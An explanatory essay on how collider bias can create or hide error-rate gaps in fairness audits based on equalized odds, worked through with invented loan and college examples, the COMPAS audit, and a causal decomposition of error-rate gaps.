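# Collider bias in fairness audits that compare error rates within the true label

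## Error rates, causal graphs and colliders

A fairness audit checks whether a predictive model works differently for different groups of people. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict who will reoffend, and hospitals to predict who has a disease. In one common kind of audit, the auditor takes people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who repaid, and compares how often the model was wrong about them in each group. Many auditors read a difference as evidence of unfairness. Collider bias can create such a difference even when the model has no connection to group membership. It arises because two unrelated things that both influence an outcome usually become related among people who share that outcome.

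Comparisons by group are routine, particularly in medicine. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call the practice ubiquitous and critical for assessing fairness, but warn that using it uncritically can mislead practitioners.

Below, A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and X stands for the features that the predictor takes as input. Y is the label, the outcome that the auditor treats as true, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the predictor's yes-or-no output.

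### Two error rates

In an example with invented counts, a college uses school records to predict which of 200 new students will graduate. A positive label means that the student graduated, and a positive prediction means that the college predicted the student would.

| | Graduated | Did not graduate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, predicted positive | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Group 1, predicted negative | 12 | 30 | 42 |
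| Group 2, predicted positive | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Group 2, predicted negative | 8 | 51 | 59 |

The true positive rate is the share predicted positive among people whose label is positive. It is 80% in both groups (48 of 60 graduates in Group 1 and 32 of 40 in Group 2). The false positive rate is the share predicted positive among people whose label is negative. It is 25% in Group 1 (10 of 40) and 15% in Group 2 (9 of 60). An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in either rate. Here the gap is zero for the true positive rate and ten percentage points for the false positive rate. A false positive can help or hurt, depending on the use. A student wrongly predicted to graduate may gain a place, while a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend may be kept in jail.

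Two more quantities describe each group as a whole. The base rate is the share of the group whose label is positive, 60% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. The share predicted positive is 58% in Group 1 and 41% in Group 2. A single identity ties all four together:

share predicted positive = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For Group 1 this gives 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.58. Two groups with identical error rates but different base rates therefore receive positive predictions at different rates, unless the predictor is no better than chance. If the college's false positive rate in Group 2 rose to 25%, both error rates would match across the groups, but the shares predicted positive would still differ, at 58% and 47%.

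### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the comparison of error rates into a formal criterion called equalized odds. A predictor satisfies it if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. For yes-or-no labels and two groups, coded 0 and 1, that means

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

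The upright bar reads "among people with". At y = 1 the equation makes the true positive rates equal, and at y = 0 it makes the false positive rates equal. The college's predictor meets the first condition and fails the second. (It would pass a weaker test from the same paper, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the positive label.)

Much of the appeal of equalized odds is that it compares people who had the same outcome, graduates with graduates and dropouts with dropouts. Nobody expects a model to make the same forecast for students who graduated and students who dropped out, and whole groups contain different mixes of the two whenever base rates differ. The reasoning is that if two people had the same outcome, their group should not have changed their chance of a favourable forecast.

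Demographic parity, by contrast, requires the share predicted positive to be equal across groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes it as perhaps the most common non-causal notion of fairness. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to it. First, a firm could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, where base rates differ, a predictor that was right about everyone would violate it. A perfect forecast for the college would select 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds, since both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

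They also argued that the test gives decision makers an incentive to improve their models. A model that performs well only on the majority fails the test, so the burden of poor prediction shifts from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better features and data. But equal error rates alone don't show that a model is good, because a useless predictor can also have them. For example, a forecast that every student will graduate gives both groups rates of 100%.

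Equalized odds is also easy to check. An auditor needs only each person's group, label and prediction, not access to the model, which is how the news organisation ProPublica could audit COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. Hardt and colleagues call this type of criterion "oblivious" and chose it to avoid subjective interpretation of particular features. But they also proved that different dependency structures, on which intuitions about fairness may differ, can produce the same joint statistics of group, label and prediction, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

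The counts in the college's table are consistent with two explanations for the gap in false positive rates. The model might use a higher threshold for Group 2. Or it might use the same threshold for everybody, and the gap might exist because the students who dropped out in Group 1 had better school records than those who dropped out in Group 2.

### Open and blocked paths

To tell such stories apart, an auditor has to assume some account of how the data came about, and a causal graph is a compact way to write one down. Each variable is a point. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first has a causal effect on the second, and leaving an arrow out assumes that there is no direct effect. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path can make the variables at its two ends associated if it is open, but not if it is blocked. Conditioning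 on a variable means looking only at cases in which it takes a given value. This opens some paths and blocks others, so which paths are open depends partly on what the analyst conditions on.

A path can run through a middle variable in three ways. All three occur in a loan example from Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. In their graph, race influences an applicant's credit rating, and the rating influences whether the applicant repays. Race also influences hair colour, which has no effect on repayment. The loan's interest rate influences repayment and has no connection to race. (Real lenders tend to charge riskier borrowers more, so this last assumption is a simplification.)

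Race → credit rating → repayment is a chain. The chain is open, so race and repayment are associated in the population. The association disappears among applicants with the same credit rating, because in this graph race affects repayment only through the rating.

Hair colour ← race → credit rating is a fork. Race influences both hair colour and credit rating, so the two are associated although neither affects the other. Within a single race, they are independent.

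In the path credit rating → repayment ← interest rate, repayment is a collider because both arrows point to it. The path is blocked by default, because sharing an effect does not by itself make two causes associated. Conditioning on repayment opens the path.

With L, M and R for the left, middle and right variables, the rules are as follows.

| Arrangement | No conditioning | Conditioning on M | Conditioning on a separate effect of M |
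|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: L → M → R | open | blocked | open |
| Fork: L ← M → R | open | blocked | open |
| Collider: L → M ← R | blocked | open | open |

The last column matters because analysts often cannot observe M itself and use some trace of it. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a causality blog at UCLA, states that a collider no longer blocks a path once the analyst conditions on it or on any of its descendants, meaning the variables that it affects directly or through others. Because an effect of M is evidence about M, conditioning on it is enough to open a path where M is a collider, though not to close a chain or a fork completely. For example, an arrest record is an effect of both an offence and policing, so an auditor who compares people with the same arrest record conditions on a descendant of the offence.

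On a longer path, the same rules apply at every middle variable, and a block at any one of them blocks the whole path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the two are independent. If a path is open, they are normally associated, although two open paths can in principle cancel each other exactly. Baer and colleagues work out what such a cancellation would require in the loan example. To satisfy equalized odds while using the credit rating, their predictor has to take race as an input, so that its direct use of race offsets the association through the rating. It also needs random noise in the predictions for one group, to make the spread of the errors equal. Baer and colleagues count these requirements among the reasons to think equalized odds misleading.

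### Why a collider links its causes

The rule for colliders is the least intuitive of the three. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, retell an example about a party after which some guests develop a fever. Some of these guests ate tainted sandwiches, some had caught the flu before the party, and some had both causes. Whether a guest had the flu is unrelated to whether they ate the sandwiches.

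In an invented example, 100 of 200 guests ate the sandwiches, and 10 people in each group have the flu. Suppose that the tainted sandwiches cause a fever in half of those who ate them, that flu causes a fever in 80% of those who have it, that the two act independently, and that nothing else causes fever. Then 54 sandwich eaters have a fever, and 9 of them have the flu. Only 8 non-eaters have a fever, and all 8 have the flu, since they have no other possible cause. Flu is equally common among eaters and non-eaters overall, but among guests with a fever, 17% of eaters and 100% of non-eaters have it.

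The association between the sandwich and flu comes entirely from looking only at guests with a fever, among whom the absence of one cause makes the other more likely. Eating the sandwich did not affect whether any guest had flu. Statisticians call this "explaining away", or Berkson's paradox.

Among the guests who stayed well, however, 1 of 46 sandwich eaters and 2 of 92 non-eaters have the flu. These proportions are the same, so conditioning on "no fever" has created no association. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when two causes are independent to begin with, the bias at a given value of the collider is zero if their effects on the probability of that value multiply. Otherwise, the sign of the bias depends on the direction of the departure from multiplication. In the example, the chance of staying well is one half after a sandwich alone, one fifth with the flu alone, and one tenth with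 both, which is the product of the first two. The chance of a fever does not multiply in this way. A fairness audit also conditions on two values of its label, the positive one for the true positive rate and the negative one for the false positive rate. Collider bias can therefore produce a gap in one error rate but not the other, so equality in one rate does not rule the bias out.

### The label as a collider

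Suppose now that a lender predicts repayment from the interest rate alone. In the graph that Baer and colleagues drew, the interest rate is unrelated to race, so the share predicted positive is the same for every race. The predictor nevertheless violates equalized odds, because race (through the credit rating) and the interest rate both influence repayment, and the test conditions on repayment. Without the details of lending, the graph is

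A → Y ← X → Ŷ

The argument holds even if readers reject the first arrow because race or sex does not itself cause anyone to repay a loan. Pfohl and colleagues do not treat group membership as a direct cause, and instead draw a two-headed arrow between A and Y to represent unobserved factors that influence the outcome and vary between groups. Under the rules in *d-Separation Without Tears*, the heads of a two-headed arrow count like any others, so two arrowheads still meet at Y.

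The path from A to Ŷ is A → Y ← X → Ŷ. The fork at X leaves the path open unless someone conditions on X, so only the collider at Y blocks it. Across the whole population, the prediction is therefore not associated with group membership. But the auditor holds Y fixed, which opens the path. Group membership and the prediction become associated among people with the same label, and the auditor finds an error-rate gap that the predictor did not produce.

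## A loan screen that ignores group membership but shows unequal error rates

We can calculate the size of such a gap exactly for an invented bank with 400 applicants from group 0 and 400 from group 1. Half of each group has steady income (X = 1), and the bank's screen approves those people and no one else, 200 in each group. The screen does not use group membership, and steady income cannot stand in for it because it is equally common in both groups.

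Whether an applicant repays (Y = 1) depends on income and on family wealth, which the bank does not see. Applicants with both steady income and family wealth repay 90% of the time, those with only one of the two 50%, and those with neither 10%. Three quarters of group 0 and one quarter of group 1 have family wealth. Within each group, wealth is unrelated to income. A steady earner in group 0 therefore repays with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the probabilities for the other three combinations of group and income are calculated the same way.

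| Chance of repaying | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income (X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No steady income (X = 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

To calculate error rates, an auditor has to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and lenders rarely find that out. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) avoids this problem in its loan example by stipulating what would happen if everyone received a loan. The example here uses the same stipulation.

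### Error rates by Bayes' rule

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, approved | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Group 0, refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Group 1, approved | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Group 1, refused | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The base rate is 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. Since the screen approves all steady earners and nobody else, its true positive rate is the share of repayers who have steady income. Bayes' rule gives that share from the chances in the first table:

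Pr(X = 1 | Y = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) × Pr(X = 1) / Pr(Y = 1)

The true positive rate is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 66.7% in group 0 and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 75% in group 1. Replacing repayment with default in the same formula gives false positive rates of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 25% in group 0 and 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 33.3% in group 1.

The bank approves exactly half of each group, but it approves both repayers and defaulters in group 1 at a rate 8.3 percentage points higher than in the other group. This is possible because group 1 contains more defaulters, whom the screen approves less often than repayers. An auditor with only the four rates for repayers and defaulters might well conclude that the bank favours group 1. A difference that holds in every subgroup but vanishes in the whole is a form of Simpson's paradox.

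*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) defines bias in measuring discrimination as the estimate minus the correct value. Group membership has no effect on approval at this bank, so the correct value is zero and all 8.3 points are bias. The paper illustrates collider bias with a hiring system that researchers study through labour union records, where both political belief and being hired make a person more likely to appear. A more careful analyst could avoid that collider by choosing another data source, but an error-rate audit conditions on the collider by definition.

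### Why more of group 1's repayers had steady income

Splitting the repayers by wealth shows where the gap comes from.

| Repayers who had | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income and family wealth | 135 | 45 |
| Steady income only | 25 | 75 |
| Family wealth only | 75 | 25 |
| Neither | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 240 | 160 |

Most people who repaid had family wealth, steady income, or both. In group 0, 210 of the 240 repayers had family wealth, and many of those 210 had no steady income. In group 1, only 70 of the 160 repayers had family wealth, but 75 of the other 90 had steady income. The screen approves people with steady income, so it approves a larger share of group 1's repayers.

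The reasoning for defaulters is similar. A person with steady income who defaults usually lacks family wealth, and that combination is three times as common in group 1. Of the 80 steady earners in group 1 who default, 75 have no family wealth.

Among repayers with family wealth, 64% had steady income in both groups (135 of 210 and 45 of 70). Among repayers without it, 83% did, again in both groups. The whole gap is a difference in the mix of wealthy and unwealthy repayers. In the graph

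A → family wealth → Y ← X → Ŷ

conditioning on Y opens the path at the collider, and conditioning on wealth as well blocks it again, because wealth is the middle of a chain. An auditor who had data on wealth could therefore remove the gap. The bank lacks those data, though, and an auditor working from the bank's files would lack them too.

### Why unequal base rates force a gap

The numbers above are not a special case. Write q for a group's approval rate, p for its base rate, T for its true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. The identity from the college example then reads

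q = T × p + F × (1 − p) = F + (T − F) × p

Suppose that two groups have the same approval rate and the same error rates, but base rates p₀ and p₁. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

0 = (T − F) × (p₀ − p₁)

If the base rates differ, T must equal F. A screen with T = F approves repayers and defaulters equally often, so it is no better than a lottery. Any better screen that approves both groups at the same rate must therefore have at least one error rate that differs between the groups.

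Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove the result this way in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, but the result is older than their paper. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits a version of it to Barocas and colleagues. The proof requires no causal graph or assumption about how the screen works, so it would also hold for a bank that deliberately used group membership to equalize approval rates across groups.

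Bargh and colleagues give a mortgage example in which a bank preselects applicants for closer inspection. Of the 6,000 applicants who are experienced workers, a third repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 who are young workers. The bank can preselect 30% of each group with a true positive rate of 70% in both, but the false positive rates are then 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones. To make the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all 30% in both groups, the bank has to select applicants at random.

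They also show the conflict geometrically, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a given approval rate q and base rate p, the possible pairs of rates lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p, which passes through the point where both rates equal q. For the loan screen, group 0's line has slope −2/3 and group 1's has slope −3/2. The lines cross only where both rates are 50%, as they would be if a coin toss decided each loan. As the screen becomes more informative, each group moves up its own line from that point, so the two groups cannot have the same pair of rates.

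Bargh and colleagues note that the gap arises even if the model is independent of group membership, yet they call it unfair behaviour caused purely by the imbalance in base rates. The algebra shows only that two statistical conditions conflict, and someone who thinks that only one of them expresses fairness has no reason to call a violation of the other unfair. The choice matters in practice because regulators do not all use the same condition. According to Bargh and colleagues, an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates and does not explicitly mention error rates. The loan screen would pass that comparison and fail equalized odds.

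### What sets the size and sign

The identity guarantees a gap somewhere, but does not determine which error rate it affects, how large it is or which group has the higher rate. For yes-or-no variables, a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues supplies all three. Let s be the share of each group with steady income, and let a and b be the chances of repaying with and without it, with a subscript for the group. Applied to the loan screen, their formula for the gap in true positive rates, group 1 minus group 0, is

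s(1 − s) × (a₁b₀ − a₀b₁) / (p₀p₁)

With the bank's numbers, this is 0.25 × (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.083, the 8.3 points found above. Replacing each chance of repaying in the formula with the corresponding chance of defaulting gives the gap in false positive rates.

The term in the middle bracket determines the sign of the true positive gap. It is positive when a₁/b₁ is larger than a₀/b₀, meaning steady income multiplies the chance of repaying by more in group 1 than in group 0. Here, steady income triples the chance in group 1 (from 0.2 to 0.6) and doubles it in group 0 (from 0.4 to 0.8). If it doubled the chance in both groups, steady earners would make up the same share of repayers in each, and the gap would be zero.

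The table below changes only group 1's chances. Group 0 keeps its chances of 0.8 and 0.4, its true positive rate of 66.7% and its false positive rate of 25%. In every row, the screen ignores group membership and approves half of each group.

| Group 1's chances of repaying, with and without steady income | Group 1's base rate | True positive gap (points) | False positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
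| 0.6 and 0.2 | 40% | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 30% | 0 | +17.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 40% | +20.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 25% | −6.7 | +21.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 60% | +8.3 | −12.5 |

With chances of 0.4 and 0.2, an auditor who compared only true positive rates would find no gap, even though 42.9% of group 1's defaulters and 25% of group 0's are approved. With chances of 0.7 and 0.1, the false positive rates match, but the true positive rates are more than 20 points apart. Group 1's base rate is 40% both in this case and in the original one, so the base rates alone do not determine the size of either gap.

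In the first four rows, at least one gap is positive. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever two causes push the collider in opposite directions. In those rows, steady income raises the chance of repaying in both groups, and membership of group 1 lowers it (through wealth) at both income levels. So a screen of this kind will look lenient towards the group with poorer repayment prospects on at least one error rate, and possibly both.

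The last row breaks that pattern, because members of group 1 repay more often than members of group 0 if they have steady income, and less often if they don't. Nguyen and colleagues show that the two gaps then have opposite signs. Both groups in that row have a base rate of 60%, but both error rates still differ between them because income predicts repayment better in group 1. Error rates can therefore differ without unequal base rates, although unequal base rates force a gap when approval rates match.

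The gap in percentage points also depends on s. It is small when almost everyone or almost no one has steady income, because the factor s(1 − s) is then close to zero. The odds ratio does not depend on s. Among repayers, the odds of approval are 3 to 1 in group 1 and 2 to 1 in group 0, a ratio of 1.5. If only a tenth of each group had steady income, the true positive rates would fall to 25% and 18.2%, but the odds ratio would still be 1.5. Two auditors can therefore disagree about which of two banks has the bigger gap if one reports odds ratios and the other reports percentage points.

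So far steady income has been equally common in both groups, which is rarely true of real features. Nguyen and colleagues cover the case where the two causes are already associated. The odds ratio among people with the same label is then the population odds ratio multiplied by the same factor as before, here 1.5. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have steady income. The population odds ratio is 1/1.5, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 1. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 33.3%. The screen satisfies equalized odds, although it approves 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The collider bias is still present, but it cancels the population association between group membership and steady income.

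### How a lender who discriminates can pass

The same cancellation can hide discrimination by the bank. Suppose that in the original groups, where half of each has steady income, the bank now rejects one in nine of the steady earners in group 1, at random, because of their group. The true positive rate in group 1 falls from 75% to 75% × 8/9 = 66.7%, the same as in group 0. An auditor who applies the test of equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, would clear this bank but would have faulted it when it ignored group membership.

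The false positive rate in group 1 falls too, from 33.3% to 29.6%, but it stays above group 0's 25%. An auditor who checks full equalized odds would still find a gap, but it would make the bank look lenient towards group 1 when the bank is in fact mistreating that group.

A bank can pass the full test by discriminating in both directions. If it rejects one in 13 steady earners in group 1 and approves one in 13 applicants without steady income in group 0, the error rates match exactly.

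| Policy | True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | Approval rate, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all steady earners and nobody else | 66.7%, 75% | 25%, 33.3% | 50%, 50% |
| Refuse one in nine steady earners in group 1 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 25%, 29.6% | 50%, 44.4% |
| Refuse one in 13 steady earners in group 1, approve one in 13 others in group 0 | 69.2%, 69.2% | 30.8%, 30.8% | 53.8%, 46.2% |

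If both groups have the same error rates, the identity implies that their approval rates differ by (T − F) × (p₀ − p₁), so any informative screen that satisfies equalized odds must approve group 0 more often. The bank knows only income and group membership, and income has the same distribution in both groups, so it can favour group 0 only by using membership. Requiring this bank to satisfy equalized odds would therefore mean requiring it to discriminate against group 1, unless it gave up on predicting repayment or collected better data. The predictor in Baer and colleagues' loan example likewise needed race as an input and random noise to pass.

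A defender of equalized odds could answer that the bank should collect better data, and that the test was meant to push it to do so. That is a fair reply if information about family wealth is available and the bank may lawfully use it. But the test is still not good evidence about what the bank is doing now, because it fails the bank that treats equal earners alike and passes the one that doesn't.

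An auditor who compared applicants with equal features would catch both discriminating policies, because steady earners in group 1 would have a lower approval rate than steady earners in group 0. But data on features do not settle every case. Hardt and colleagues' result about indistinguishable dependency structures concerned tests that use only group, label and prediction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) extends the point to tests that also use the features. The analyst first names "resolving" variables, through which group membership may acceptably influence the prediction. Any influence that reaches the prediction by another route is unresolved discrimination. The proof constructs two causal graphs that generate the same joint distribution of group, label, features and best predictor. The predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of the graphs,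 so no statistic computed from the data can in general tell them apart. The theorem covers both the best unconstrained predictor and the best predictor under equalized odds. The auditor therefore also needs to know how the features came about.

### Approved applicants who repay at different rates

The original screen, which approves steady earners and nobody else, is open to a complaint that has nothing to do with collider bias. Its approved applicants repay 80% of the time in group 0 and 60% of the time in group 1. This comparison conditions on the prediction and looks at the label, the reverse of an error-rate audit. Garg and colleagues call equality on this measure predictive parity, and they connect it to the error rates with an equation:

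repayment rate among the approved × approval rate = true positive rate × base rate

The share of group 0 that the screen approves and that repays is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4. For group 1, it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Members of group 0 have stronger grounds for this complaint. The screen refuses every applicant who has family wealth but no steady income and approves every steady earner without family wealth, though both kinds of applicant repay half the time. Of these applicants, group 0 has 150 who are refused and 50 who are approved, while group 1 has 50 who are refused and 150 who are approved. If the bank charges everyone the same interest rate, it also earns less on its loans to group 1.

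Achieving predictive parity would widen the error-rate gap. Garg and colleagues show that when approval rates are equal, predictive parity requires true positive rates to be inversely proportional to base rates. At this bank, group 1's true positive rate is now 1.125 times group 0's, and it would have to be 1.5 times as high.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a real lender close to the invented bank. They audited about 80,000 personal loans from this US online lender, whose model excludes race and gender. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs. It was accurate for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. At any given interest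 rate the lender charged, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than White borrowers, which suggests that the lender's model makes the same error.

They suggest, as one possible explanation among many, that groups differ in access to informal financial support, which helps people through a bad month but does not appear in a loan file. Family wealth plays that role in the invented bank. There is some evidence that this explanation is incomplete. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Income and wealth together accounted for at most 10% to 35% of the differences in repayment by race, parental income and home town. Bakker and colleagues found some evidence that transfers within social networks matter, but concluded that these are unlikely to explain the differences fully.

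When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its predictions matched observed default rates in every group. Under that model, approval rates for Black applicants would fall by three percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. US fair lending law forbids lenders from using race in this way, and without race, the model's predictions still don't match default rates across racial groups.

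In the credit data, the two comparisons can suggest opposite biases. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. By that comparison, the score is too generous to Black borrowers. Yet an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black borrowers receive lower scores than others with the same later repayment, which looks like bias against them. At the invented bank, both comparisons make group 1 look favoured. The credit data differ because average scores are far apart to begin with, at 719 for White individuals and 621 for Black individuals. The invented bank shows the same pattern if 80% of group 0 has steady income and group 1 stays at 50%. The true positive rate is then 88.9% in group 0 and 75% in group 1, while approved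 applicants still repay at 80% in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

Comparing repayment rates among approved applicants also has a weakness as a test. At the invented bank, all approved applicants look identical on paper, so the difference between repayment rates of 80% and 60% means that the same recorded income goes with different risks in the two groups. Real lenders approve people at many levels of risk. Coots and colleagues describe a lender who estimates everyone's risk perfectly and lends to all applicants whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved members of one group have a risk of 2% and most of those in another have a risk of 9%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender has made no mistakes and applied the same standard to both. This problem, called inframarginality, led Coots and colleagues to compare profits instead, assuming that a lender who prices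 risk correctly earns about the same from each group.

Someone intent on discriminating can pass this kind of check too. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that scores and outcomes alone are not enough to tell whether risk scores are honest estimates or were designed to produce racial disparities. It describes an official who applies the same 30% risk threshold to all defendants but alters the scores so that nobody in one group lies above it. The paper adds that there is no evidence of organisations deliberately ignoring relevant information when they build such scores. The invented bank could use a cruder method, turning away one in nine of group 1's steady earners at random, and the repayment rate among those it approves would remain unchanged at 60%. Coots and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their profit test, which would miss a lender who refused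 a random subset of minority applicants and offered fair terms to the rest.

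## COMPAS: splitting a false positive gap into its causal parts

The invented bank's gap is easy to explain because the example specifies what causes every outcome. An auditor of a real predictor sees only the gap and has to infer its cause. The best-known case is COMPAS, a risk score from Northpointe that courts across the US have used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial.

### ProPublica's audit

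In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or higher as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. It counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, although an arrest is only a stand-in for an offence.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
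|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
| Black defendants, low risk | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| White defendants, higher risk | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| White defendants, low risk | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |

The false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The true positive rates were 72.0% and 52.3%, so COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders. ProPublica also fitted a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Because that regression also conditions on reoffending, it can have the same collider bias as the error rates.

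Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. According to ProPublica's summary, the company argued that the score was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. In the table, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended. Predictive parity requires these two rates to be equal, and COMPAS comes close to meeting it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that ProPublica's data contained too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within one label and so depends little on how many people have each label. The figures of 63% and 59% depend on that mix, so they are probably too high.

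In the loan screen, the bank approved half of each group, and a gap appeared only when the auditor held the label fixed. COMPAS rated 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants as higher risk, so its gap exists even without holding the label fixed. The odds of a higher-risk score were 2.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants overall, 2.7 times among non-reoffenders and 2.3 times among reoffenders. Collider bias is therefore unlikely to have created the whole gap, though it may have enlarged it or hidden part of it. The rest could come from race itself, from prior convictions, or from traits such as age that happen to differ between the groups.

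### Three thought experiments

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, developed a method for dividing an error-rate gap among its causal sources. They were motivated partly by US discrimination law, which requires plaintiffs to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity. An error-rate gap alone does not establish that connection.

In Zhang and Bareinboim's graph of the COMPAS setting, race (A) influences prior convictions (W), and both influence reoffending (Y). Other demographic traits such as age (Z) also influence reoffending, and unobserved factors link them to race. The predictor may use A, W and Z. To show what error rates leave out, Zhang and Bareinboim imagine an extreme population in which A, W and Z always equal one another. A predictor that uses only race has the same false positive gap there as one that uses only prior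 convictions or only age.

Their method separates these cases with three thought experiments about people who did not reoffend.

The direct error rate is the change in the share of white non-reoffenders with a positive prediction when their race is entered as Black and their prior convictions and age stay the same. If a person's prediction changes, the predictor is using race itself.

For the indirect error rate, the predictor still receives "white" as the person's race, but the prior convictions change to what they would have been if the person had been Black. The person is still assumed to be a non-reoffender, even if the extra convictions would have made reoffending more likely.

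The spurious error rate is the difference between the predictions that Black and white non-reoffenders would have received if all of them had been white. Race then has the same influence on everyone, so any remaining difference must come from traits that race does not affect.

With white coded as 0 and Black as 1, the three quantities add up to the observed gap as follows:

gap = direct (0→1) − indirect (1→0) − spurious (1→0)

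The arrows show the direction of the imagined change. The last two terms have minus signs because they describe a change from Black to white. A NIPS reviewer of *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018) found this unintuitive. The formula is easier to follow as a sequence of four false positive rates.

| Rate | People | Race that the predictor receives | Prior convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
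| 1 | White non-reoffenders | White | As they are |
| 2 | White non-reoffenders | Black | As they are |
| 3 | White non-reoffenders | Black | As they would be if the person were Black |
| 4 | Black non-reoffenders | Black | As they are |

The direct part of the gap is rate 2 minus rate 1, the indirect part is rate 3 minus rate 2, and the spurious part is rate 4 minus rate 3. Rates 2 and 3 cancel when the parts are added, leaving rate 4 minus rate 1, which is the observed gap. This holds for any predictor and any causal graph. Zhang and Bareinboim include the minus signs in the indirect and spurious parts they report, so their figures can also be added directly.

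### The loan screen's gap is all spurious

Zhang and Bareinboim note that conditioning on Y, a collider, makes its causes dependent. They represent this by redrawing the graph without Y and adding a two-headed arrow between any variables that the conditioning has linked. A path through such an arrow is not causal, so its contribution to the gap counts as spurious.

In the loan screen example, repayers take the place of non-reoffenders, so rate 1 is group 0's true positive rate of 66.7%. Changing their recorded group to 1 would not change the screen's decisions, because the screen ignores group membership. Their income would also be the same in group 1, because group membership does not affect income. Rates 2 and 3 are therefore also 66.7%. Rate 4 is group 1's true positive rate of 75%, so the entire 8.3-point gap is spurious. The 8.3-point gap in false positive rates is also entirely spurious.

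The decomposition also detects the discrimination in both directions that let the bank pass equalized odds. Rate 1, the approval rate for repayers outside group 1, is 69.2%. Under the rule for group 1, which turns away one in 13 steady earners, the same repayers would have an approval rate of 61.5%. Group 1's actual repayers have a rate of 69.2%, so the gap of zero is the sum of a direct part of −7.7 points and a spurious part of +7.7. The direct part shows that the bank treats applicants differently because of their group. The false positive rates split in the same way.

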